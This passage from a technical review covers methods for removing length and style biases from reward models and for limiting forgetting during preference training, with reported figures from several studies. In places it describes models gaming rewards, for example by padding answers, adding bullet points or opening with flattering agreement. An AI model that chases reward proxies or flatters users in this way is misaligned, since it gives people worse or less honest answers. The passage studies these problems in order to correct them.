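Zhao and colleagues compared this method with the alternatives on Qwen2.5-7B. The accuracy columns show how often each reward model agreed with annotators, and the last two columns describe chat models trained with DPO on that reward model's labels.

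| Reward model | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | Length-controlled win rate | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 227 |
| *ODIN* | 78.6% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 244 |
| Bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 62.2% | 174 |

Bias fitting gave the most balanced reward model and the shortest answers. Scores for instruction-following and multi-turn chat also rose slightly, but the researchers did not test mathematics, code or factual recall. They also question whether the goal should be zero correlation between length and reward, since people often prefer detailed answers for good reasons and some users ask for them.

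### Causal and counterfactual training

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from a more general requirement. If *Z* is a feature that should not matter, such as length or a flattering opening, changing *Z* alone should leave the reward unchanged. Testing this directly requires a second version of each answer that differs only in *Z*. As they point out, it is very hard to know what a 100-token answer would have been at 50 tokens. They therefore settle for a weaker condition that ordinary data can test. They sort the answers into bins by *Z* and penalise any difference between the distributions of rewards in different bins:

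$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

*P<sub>m</sub>* is the distribution of rewards in bin *m*. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ in average, spread or shape. Individual answers can still get unfair scores when the distributions match. For example, a reward model could overrate padding on half the prompts and underrate it on the other half, and the bins would still match. In a "conditional" version, the researchers compare preferred answers only with preferred answers, and rejected answers only with rejected ones. This allows one bin to contain more good answers than another.

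To test the method on sycophancy, the researchers built questions in which an unsure user suggests the right answer. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opened 80% of the preferred replies and 20% of the rejected ones. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, Llama-3 8B used the phrase in all 50 sampled replies on 92.7% of the test prompts. The basic correction reduced this to 62.6%, and the conditional version to 19.8%. Since the user was always right, the experiment shows that the method can suppress a stock phrase, but not that the model would correct a user who was wrong. The researchers' length experiment again used only win rates.

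They did measure accuracy on a simpler task, deciding whether a review is positive or negative. They selected the training data so that every positive review mentioned a particular topic, such as food in restaurant reviews. On restaurant reviews, both corrections raised accuracy from about 70% to above 97%. On film reviews that mentioned the topics, the basic correction raised accuracy from 74% to 88%, but the conditional version lowered it to 58%, even though it left the least bias.

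Training on counterfactual pairs attempts the direct comparison after all, with a language model writing the second version. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes one such method, Crome, which teaches a reward model to tell real improvements from superficial changes of style. The heart attack answers in the first section illustrate the two kinds of pair this needs. The warm true answer should beat the warm false one. The warm true answer should tie with the plain true one. A developer can train for a tie by counting each answer as the winner half the time. If *d* is the gap between their scores, the loss is

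$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-d)$$

which is lowest at *d* = 0. The danger lies in faulty rewrites. If a rewrite meant to change only the tone also introduces an error, the tie label trains the reward model to ignore that error. The same paper warns that methods of this kind generally lack theoretical guarantees that they remove the bias.

### Rewarding style only when the answer is correct

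On tasks with checkable answers, a developer can keep the style reward but give it only for correct answers, so that the model has to be accurate to earn it. In the worked example from the theory section, the base model was right 70% of the time, and a reward for warmth cut this to 59%. If the same reward goes only to answers that are both warm and correct, the best policy is right 88% of the time, and 79% of its answers are warm.

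Han and colleagues use this design for brevity. The model writes several solutions to a problem. Among the correct ones, let ℓ<sub>min</sub> and ℓ<sub>max</sub> be the shortest and longest lengths. Solution *i* then earns a length reward of

$$r_{\text{length}}(i) = \begin{cases}\delta + \alpha(1-\delta)\,\dfrac{\ell_{\max}-\ell_i}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}+\varepsilon} & \text{if correct}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

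where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With α = 1 and δ = 0.5, correct solutions of 200, 300 and 400 tokens earn about 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and a wrong 40-token guess earns nothing. The comparison is also specific to each problem, so a hard problem that needs 5,000 tokens isn't judged against an easy one.

Han and colleagues' trial measured accuracy throughout, unlike most trials of length corrections. Their method cut a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's output on MATH500 from 2,918 tokens to 2,091, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.2%. With a rival method that cut the output to 1,313 tokens, accuracy was 87.6%. Under Han and colleagues' method, the model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 74.5% to 75.2%, and its MMLU score rose by 3.8 points.

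Reinforcement learning on mathematics would probably have raised the scores anyway, so the fairer comparison is with DAPO, the algorithm underlying the method. DAPO alone had a higher average, 76.0%, mainly because it did better on GSM8K (90.1% against 86.1%). With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method with the brevity reward scored higher, at 63.3% against 61.1% for DAPO. The reward for short correct solutions thus had a small effect in either direction. Teaching brevity by imitation can reduce accuracy more. In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (2025), supervised fine-tuning shortened a reasoning model's GSM8K solutions by 52% but made them less accurate.

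Open-ended answers have no program to check them, so developers may use a rubric instead. A judge model marks each criterion *j* with a grade *g<sub>j</sub>*, and the reward is the weighted average:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,g_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A weighted average lets style compensate for errors. If correctness is worth 5 points, a clear explanation 3 and a friendly tone 2, a friendly, clearly explained wrong answer earns as much as a correct answer with neither quality. Making correctness a condition for the other points prevents this, but only if the judge can recognise errors. The empathy reward that Shi and colleagues tested resembled a small rubric whose judge had no reference answers, and the model's factual recall got worse.

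Joint rewards can also bring back padding in another form, such as true but irrelevant statements. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had to use a separate reward for relevance to discourage these.

### When one bias replaces another

Most of these methods, except rewards that depend on a correctness check, require the developer to name the feature in advance. Park and colleagues acknowledge this limit for R-DPO, which needs an explicit penalty and may not stop a model from exploiting features other than length. Wang and colleagues' method covers more kinds of feature, but someone still has to choose *Z* and sort the data by it.

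Correcting the reward for one feature can also increase the reward for others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) names this effect and argues that correcting a single bias redirects training towards features correlated with it. When LMSYS left length out of its regression on Arena's votes, the regression gave more credit to lists. A reward model that can't use length may likewise learn to reward lists, because longer answers tend to contain more of them.

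Forcing the correlation with length to zero doesn't prevent this. Suppose that length and the number of list items, each measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.5. The reward

$$r = \text{list items} - 0.5 \times \text{length}$$

has no correlation with length and would pass an audit for length bias. A chat model can nevertheless raise it by breaking the same words into more bullet points. Once the model does so, lists and length no longer go together as they did in the audit data, and the original correlation says little about the new answers.

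*Reward Bias Substitution* calls this a gap between measurement and optimisation. Developers usually audit a corrected reward model on existing answers, but during training it scores answers that the chat model writes in response to the correction. Park and colleagues measured such a gap in their DPO models. The rewards implied by these models had little or no correlation with length on the preference data, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward on the models' own answers, even for models trained with the length term.

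*Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed corrections to preference training and found that none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or overcorrecting. In Fein and colleagues' audit, newer reward models sometimes preferred a shorter wrong answer to a longer correct one, which is probably a case of overcorrection. *Reward Bias Substitution* also says that researchers sometimes mistake substitution for a trade-off between abilities. Substitution could explain R-DPO's low GSM8K scores. The method's length term may have shifted the reward to some other feature of chat answers that hurt mathematics, or it may have shortened the working.

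To test whether a correction to the reward removes a bias or replaces it with another, researchers would train two copies of the same chat model, one with the correction and one without. They would count the words, lists, warm phrases and expressions of certainty in each copy's answers, and test both copies on mathematics, code and factual questions. If the corrected copy writes shorter answers but uses more lists and makes more errors, the correction has replaced a bias toward length with a bias toward lists.

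## Protecting other abilities during training

Correcting a reward helps only with the styles that a developer thinks to check. Developers can also leave the reward as it is and limit how much training damages the model's other abilities. Most methods for this come from research on forgetting, so researchers usually test them with safety training or general preference data, and no trial tests a reward for style alone.

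### The KL penalty

The KL penalty in the RLHF objective limits only the average change in the model's outputs across the training prompts. If these prompts are all conversations, a change in how the model does algebra adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty then protects algebra only indirectly, by limiting changes to the parameters that conversation and algebra share.

Even among the training prompts, a small average can hide a large change. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 90% of the time and the trained model only 1% of the time. If the mix of answers within the right and wrong groups stays the same, the divergence on that prompt is

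$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.90} + 0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.10} \approx 2.22$$

If this happens on 2% of prompts and nothing changes on the rest, the average divergence is 0.044. The shift towards warmth in the theory section's worked example had a divergence of 0.36, about eight times as much.

The evidence is mixed on whether the penalty improves the trade-off or only slows training. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Lin and colleagues tried three penalty strengths with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting but lowered the final reward. Averaging the model's weights (described below) gave a much better trade-off. Below a penalty strength of 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching its best reward.

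*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more favourable result from training three small Qwen3 models on 50,000 mathematics problems and then on chat. The chat reward came from a version of the Skywork model that led RM-Bench in 2024. That model often scored well-presented wrong answers above correct ones, so style could have earned part of the reward.

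The researchers compared two directions of the penalty. The usual one, reverse KL, mainly punishes a model for writing answers that the reference model would rarely write. Forward KL swaps the two models and mainly punishes a model for abandoning answers that the reference model often gave. If *Z* is a model's probability of answering correctly, and + and − mark its distributions over correct and incorrect answers, forward KL splits into three parts:

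$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta) = \mathrm{KL}(Z_{\mathrm{ref}}\|Z_\theta) + Z_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^+_\theta) + (1-Z_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^-_\theta)$$

Only the middle part preserves ways of getting the answer right. The others keep the model close to its old error rate and its old mistakes. Suppose the reward were correctness itself, and a model that starts at 60% accuracy were trained with a penalty strength of 0.5. The training objective would then be highest at 85% accuracy under forward KL and 92% under reverse KL. CoKL, the paper's own method, keeps only the middle part, so it sets no such limit.

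In the table below, a value of 100 for mathematics means that chat training did no harm, and 0 means that it did as much harm as training without a penalty. A value of 100 for chat means that chat improved as much as it did without a penalty.

| Penalty | Mathematics (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B models) | Chat (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B models) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 68, 26, −340 | 85, 102, 78 |
| Forward KL | 71, 73, 45 | 93, 98, 102 |
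| CoKL | 72, 75, 46 | 101, 101, 104 |

Forward KL prevented 45–73% of the loss in mathematics and gave up little or none of the improvement in chat. This suggests that the penalty did more than slow training, though the trial had no early-stopped model for comparison. CoKL did slightly better on both measures at every size. However, it needs prompts with checkable answers, so it cannot protect abilities that a program cannot grade.

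The −340 exaggerates the damage because the scale measures losses relative to the loss without a penalty. On MATH500 alone the figure was −685, which means the model lost almost eight times as many points as it did without a penalty. Since accuracy cannot fall below zero, the loss without a penalty was at most about 13 points. The reverse KL model also did worse in chat, so its training may have gone wrong.

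Another variation is to periodically replace the reference model with the current model. If each round reaches its optimum, three rounds at penalty strength β lead to the same policy as one round at β/3 with the original reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that these resets nevertheless worked better than weakening the penalty, either from the start or gradually. It attributes this to each reset keeping the model near answers that the reward model scores accurately. This addresses over-optimisation rather than forgetting, because a reference that moves with the model no longer ties it to its original mathematical ability.

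### Mixing in other data

A developer can also keep training the model on what it should remember. This adds a term to the objective:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

*D*<sub>old</sub> is pretraining text or examples of older tasks, and λ sets how much they count. In an early example, known as PPO-ptx, OpenAI used pretraining text when training InstructGPT.

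Lin and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B, whose pretraining data are public, with up to four tokens of pretraining text added for every token of preference training data. This method beat weight averaging on reading comprehension but did worse than it on common-sense questions and translation. Even the largest mix contained only 1.6 billion of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens, or about 0.13%, so it may have included little text relevant to some abilities.

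Training on examples of the specific tasks that need protection takes fewer resources. To stop ChatGLM from making errors in JSON and getting its own name wrong, Hou and colleagues added a small number of human-written examples of these tasks to each training step. They report that this reduces the problem, but they published no comparison without the added examples and no figure for any resulting loss in preference scores. The method also only works on failures the developer has already noticed.

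### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging takes place after training. If θ<sub>0</sub> holds the weights before RLHF and θ the weights after it, the averaged model is

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

With α = 0.2, a weight that training moved from 0.50 to 0.80 becomes 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.56, a fifth of the way between the two. The model's behaviour may not shift by the same proportion, because its outputs do not depend linearly on its weights. A developer can therefore test several values of α without any further training.

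Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on weight changes, LoRA and distillation from the original model. All of these methods reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward. At a given reward, averaging preserved more of the older abilities than nearly all the other methods.

The effect depended on which layers the researchers averaged. Averaging only the lowest third raised both the reward and the scores on the older tasks. They suggest that chat and the older tasks share low-level features, such as representations of words, and that the two models learn partly different ones, so the averaged model can use more features.

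This led to a version with a separate ratio for each third of the network. With ratios of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, a value that training moved from 0.50 to 0.80 would end up at 0.59, 0.56 or 0.53, depending on the layer. The researchers fix the average of the ratios, then choose the values that maximize the probability of about 2,000 high-reward answers from the trained model. This step uses no data from the abilities they want to protect.

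The researchers applied averaging to Zephyr-7B-β, a public chat model trained with DPO, at an average ratio of 0.2. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The rise in win rate is about ten of 805 instructions, so the safer conclusion is that averaging did not lower it. Even that is surprising if the model kept only a fifth of the change from preference training. The researchers may have reversed the ratio in this test, which would keep four-fifths of the change.

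These trials included no mathematics or code. Averaging could also have raised the reading score partly by restoring a terser style, since terser answers score higher on that measure.

### Gradient projection

Gradient projection acts on every training step. The theory section showed that a style step harms mathematics when the two gradients conflict. Sun and colleagues remove the part of each update that affects the abilities they want to keep. They compute the loss gradient on a small set of examples for each ability and turn these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix *U*. They then subtract from the training gradient *g* whatever lies along those directions:

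$$\tilde g = g - U(U^{\top}g)$$

The theory section's example had a style gradient of (3, 1) and a mathematics gradient of (−1, 1), with an inner product of −2. The part of the style gradient that lies along the mathematics gradient is

$$\frac{-2}{(-1)^2+1^2}\,(-1,\,1) = (1,\,-1)$$

Subtracting it leaves (2, 2), whose inner product with (−1, 1) is zero. A small step against (2, 2) therefore leaves the mathematics loss unchanged to first order and still improves style 80% as much as the original step.

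The subtraction also happens when the two goals agree. A style gradient of (1, 3) has an inner product of +2 with the mathematics gradient, so an ordinary step would have lowered the mathematics loss as well. Projection turns this gradient into (2, 2) too, and the model loses that benefit. To keep it, a developer would have to subtract only when the inner product is negative.

Sun and colleagues tested projection on safety training, not on style. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests, SimpleQA measures factual recall, and IFEval measures instruction-following. Higher scores are better throughout.

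| Training | StrongReject | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 1.9 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 0.3 | 66.2 | 41.2 |
| DPO, weights averaged | 73.2 | 1.3 | 70.4 | 63.4 |
| DPO with LoRA | 87.4 | 0.6 | 69.6 | 59.0 |
| DPO, general data mixed in | 57.3 | 2.6 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
| DPO with projection | 85.9 | 3.1 | 71.6 | 63.8 |

Every method reduced the safety gain while recovering other abilities. Mixing in 10,000 general examples cancelled almost all of the gain on StrongReject, and averaging cancelled more than half of it. Projection kept about 70% of the gain and recovered most of the lost instruction-following. The trial did not measure how much people liked the answers, so it is unknown how much of the gain from a style reward these methods would cancel.

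The effect of projection depends on which examples it is based on. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO lowered the SimpleQA score from 3.3 to 1.6. Projection based only on examples of helpfulness raised it to 1.9, while examples of truthfulness raised it to 3.2. The directions also go out of date as the model changes, so the researchers recomputed them every five steps. When they computed them only once, the score was 1.5, no better than with plain DPO.

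### Choosing the preference data

Kim and colleagues discard the preference pairs most likely to cause forgetting and keep the training method unchanged. They define forgetting as the fall in a model's average score on MMLU, IFEval, HumanEval, GSM8K and ARC-Challenge (a set of science questions). They measure alignment by how often the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer than to the rejected one in new pairs.

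Their method, BALIGN, scores each pair for three risks. A pair is risky if the original model already strongly favours one of the answers, because training then either reinforces an existing preference or has to overturn it. It is risky if its vocabulary resembles that of general tasks such as mathematics. And it is risky if the two answers differ greatly in length, which bears directly on style. DPO widens a margin *m*, which splits into a part due to length and a part due to the wording:

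$$m = \bar r\,(\ell_w-\ell_l) + (r_w-r_l)\,\bar\ell$$

Here *r<sub>w</sub>* and *r<sub>l</sub>* are the average changes in log-probability per token for the preferred and rejected answers, ℓ<sub>w</sub> and ℓ<sub>l</sub> are their lengths, and bars mark averages over the two answers. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.02 in both a 200-token preferred answer and a 100-token rejected one, the margin is 0.02 × (200 − 100) = 2, which comes entirely from the difference in length.

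To test this, the researchers sorted the pairs into five equal groups by length difference and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each. Training on the most evenly matched pairs caused 0.4 points of forgetting, and training on the least evenly matched caused 2.2 points. Alignment improved by about 3 points in both cases, so large length differences in this test added forgetting without further improving alignment. Forgetting did not rise steadily across the groups, though, since the fourth caused less than the third.

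The full method keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest combined risk. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the helpfulness data.

| Training data | Forgetting (points) | GSM8K | HumanEval | Alignment gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.9 | 66.5 | – |
| All pairs | 5.4 | 76.3 | 62.8 | 3.8 |
| Random 5% | 2.1 | 83.2 | 59.1 | 3.2 |
| BALIGN's 5% | 0.9 | 85.6 | 64.6 | 4.6 |

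Most of the reduction in forgetting came from training on less data. Training on a random 5% of the data removed about 60% of the forgetting, because the model went through roughly 50 updates instead of 1,000. BALIGN reduced forgetting by another 1.2 points and gave the largest alignment gain. On the harmlessness data, random selection reduced the same model's forgetting from 5.4 points to 1.1. BALIGN reduced it only slightly further, to 0.9, but improved alignment by 10.8 points, compared with 7.0 for random selection.

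The alignment measure is calculated without the model writing any answers, so it cannot show whether people would like its replies. The trial also did not compare training on the selected 5% of pairs with stopping training on the full dataset after 50 updates, so a developer who selects pairs this way should make that comparison.

### Learning from the model's own answers

The choice of training method can also protect a model's other abilities. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on chat raised mathematics scores, while imitating chat lowered them sharply. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *RL's Razor*. They used either imitation or reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with the same prompts for both methods. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure,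 with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had learned the new task equally well.

Reinforcement learning on a new task barely changed scores on six older tests, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and HumanEval. When imitation improved performance on the new task, scores on the older tests fell. The difference between the two methods was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from imitation came with large losses on the older tests.

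To find the reason, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. Two were on-policy, meaning the model learned from answers it had just written, and two used answers from elsewhere. In each pair, one method also learned from wrong answers. The on-policy methods caused less forgetting whether or not they used wrong answers, so the source of the answers explained the difference.

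The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL from the original model, measured on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. In the classifier, measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. When the researchers trained the classifier to imitate labels chosen to keep this KL as small as possible, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. On-policy training therefore seems to help because it keeps the model close to answers it already gives. The result also supports KL as the quantity to limit, although the researchers did not test a KL penalty.

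The finding may not carry over to a style reward. When the reward is either 0 or 1, a model that already answers correctly cannot score higher by changing further. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training with such a reward converges to the successful policy closest to the original. A reward model's score has no such ceiling, so if each extra compliment or bullet point raises it, training keeps moving the model further from the original. On-policy training did not prevent losses in the Qwen3 models whose training moved from mathematics to chat without a penalty, or in OpenLLaMA-3B, which was trained on its own highest-scoring answers.

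### Blocking an unwanted trait

The methods so far protect abilities. Preventative steering instead tries to stop a model from learning a particular trait, such as sycophancy. It uses a persona vector, the kind of trait direction described in the section on warmth. During fine-tuning, the developer adds this vector *v* to the activations *h* at one layer:

$$h' = h + c\,v$$

To limit sycophancy, a developer can add a sycophancy vector to the model during training and remove it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the vector already supplies the trait that the training answers display, so training is less likely to build it into the weights. Once the vector is removed, the model should be less sycophantic than one trained without it.

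*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using training data that displayed either sycophancy or hallucination. Without the vector, trait scores ranged from 89% to 100%. At the strongest setting, sycophancy fell to 28% in Llama-3.1-8B, 60% in Qwen2.5-7B and 76% in Qwen2.5-14B, but hallucination stayed at 70% or more in all three. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the strength changed, and the answers remained coherent.

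The vectors also affected behaviour they were not meant to change. The hallucination vector cut Qwen2.5-7B's compliance with harmful requests on one test from 72% to 4%, while the sycophancy vector raised Llama's from 8% to 12%. Each result comes from a single run, and Tang and colleagues did not test mathematics, code or user preferences.

Steering can also target a smaller part of the model. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compared five places to intervene in two models and found that suppressing a trait in selected attention heads (components that move information between tokens) preserved MMLU scores best.

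To make a model warmer, a developer could train it on friendly answers while adding a sycophancy vector, in the hope that the model learns only the friendliness. How well this works would depend on how separate friendliness and sycophancy are, and Ogasawara and colleagues found them linked in Llama 2.

### What each method needs

| Method | What the developer needs | Must the developer list abilities to protect? | Main extra cost |
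|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A reference model | No, except for CoKL | Memory for a second model |
| Mixing in data | Pretraining text or task examples | Only with task examples | More text to train on |
| Weight averaging | The weights from before training | No | Testing several ratios |
| Gradient projection | 50–200 examples per ability | Yes | Memory for gradients, and about 60% more training time |
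| Data selection | A reference model and samples of general tasks | Yes | One pass through the preference data |
| On-policy training | A reward for new answers | No | Generating answers during training |
| Preventative steering | A description of the unwanted trait | No, but it must name the trait | Finding the vector and the right strength |

Projection can take a lot of memory because each direction has one number for every parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, two directions take up about 32 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Projection was still faster than mixing in general data in Sun and colleagues' trial, where supervised fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes on its own, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 4 hours 5 minutes with the added data.

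If developers protect only some abilities, training can still damage the others. Lin and colleagues showed this with AdaMerging, which uses labelled examples of a task to choose a separate averaging ratio for each layer. When they chose the ratios using reading comprehension, the resulting model did poorly on common-sense questions. A developer who protects mathematics and code in this way would still need to test the model's medical advice.
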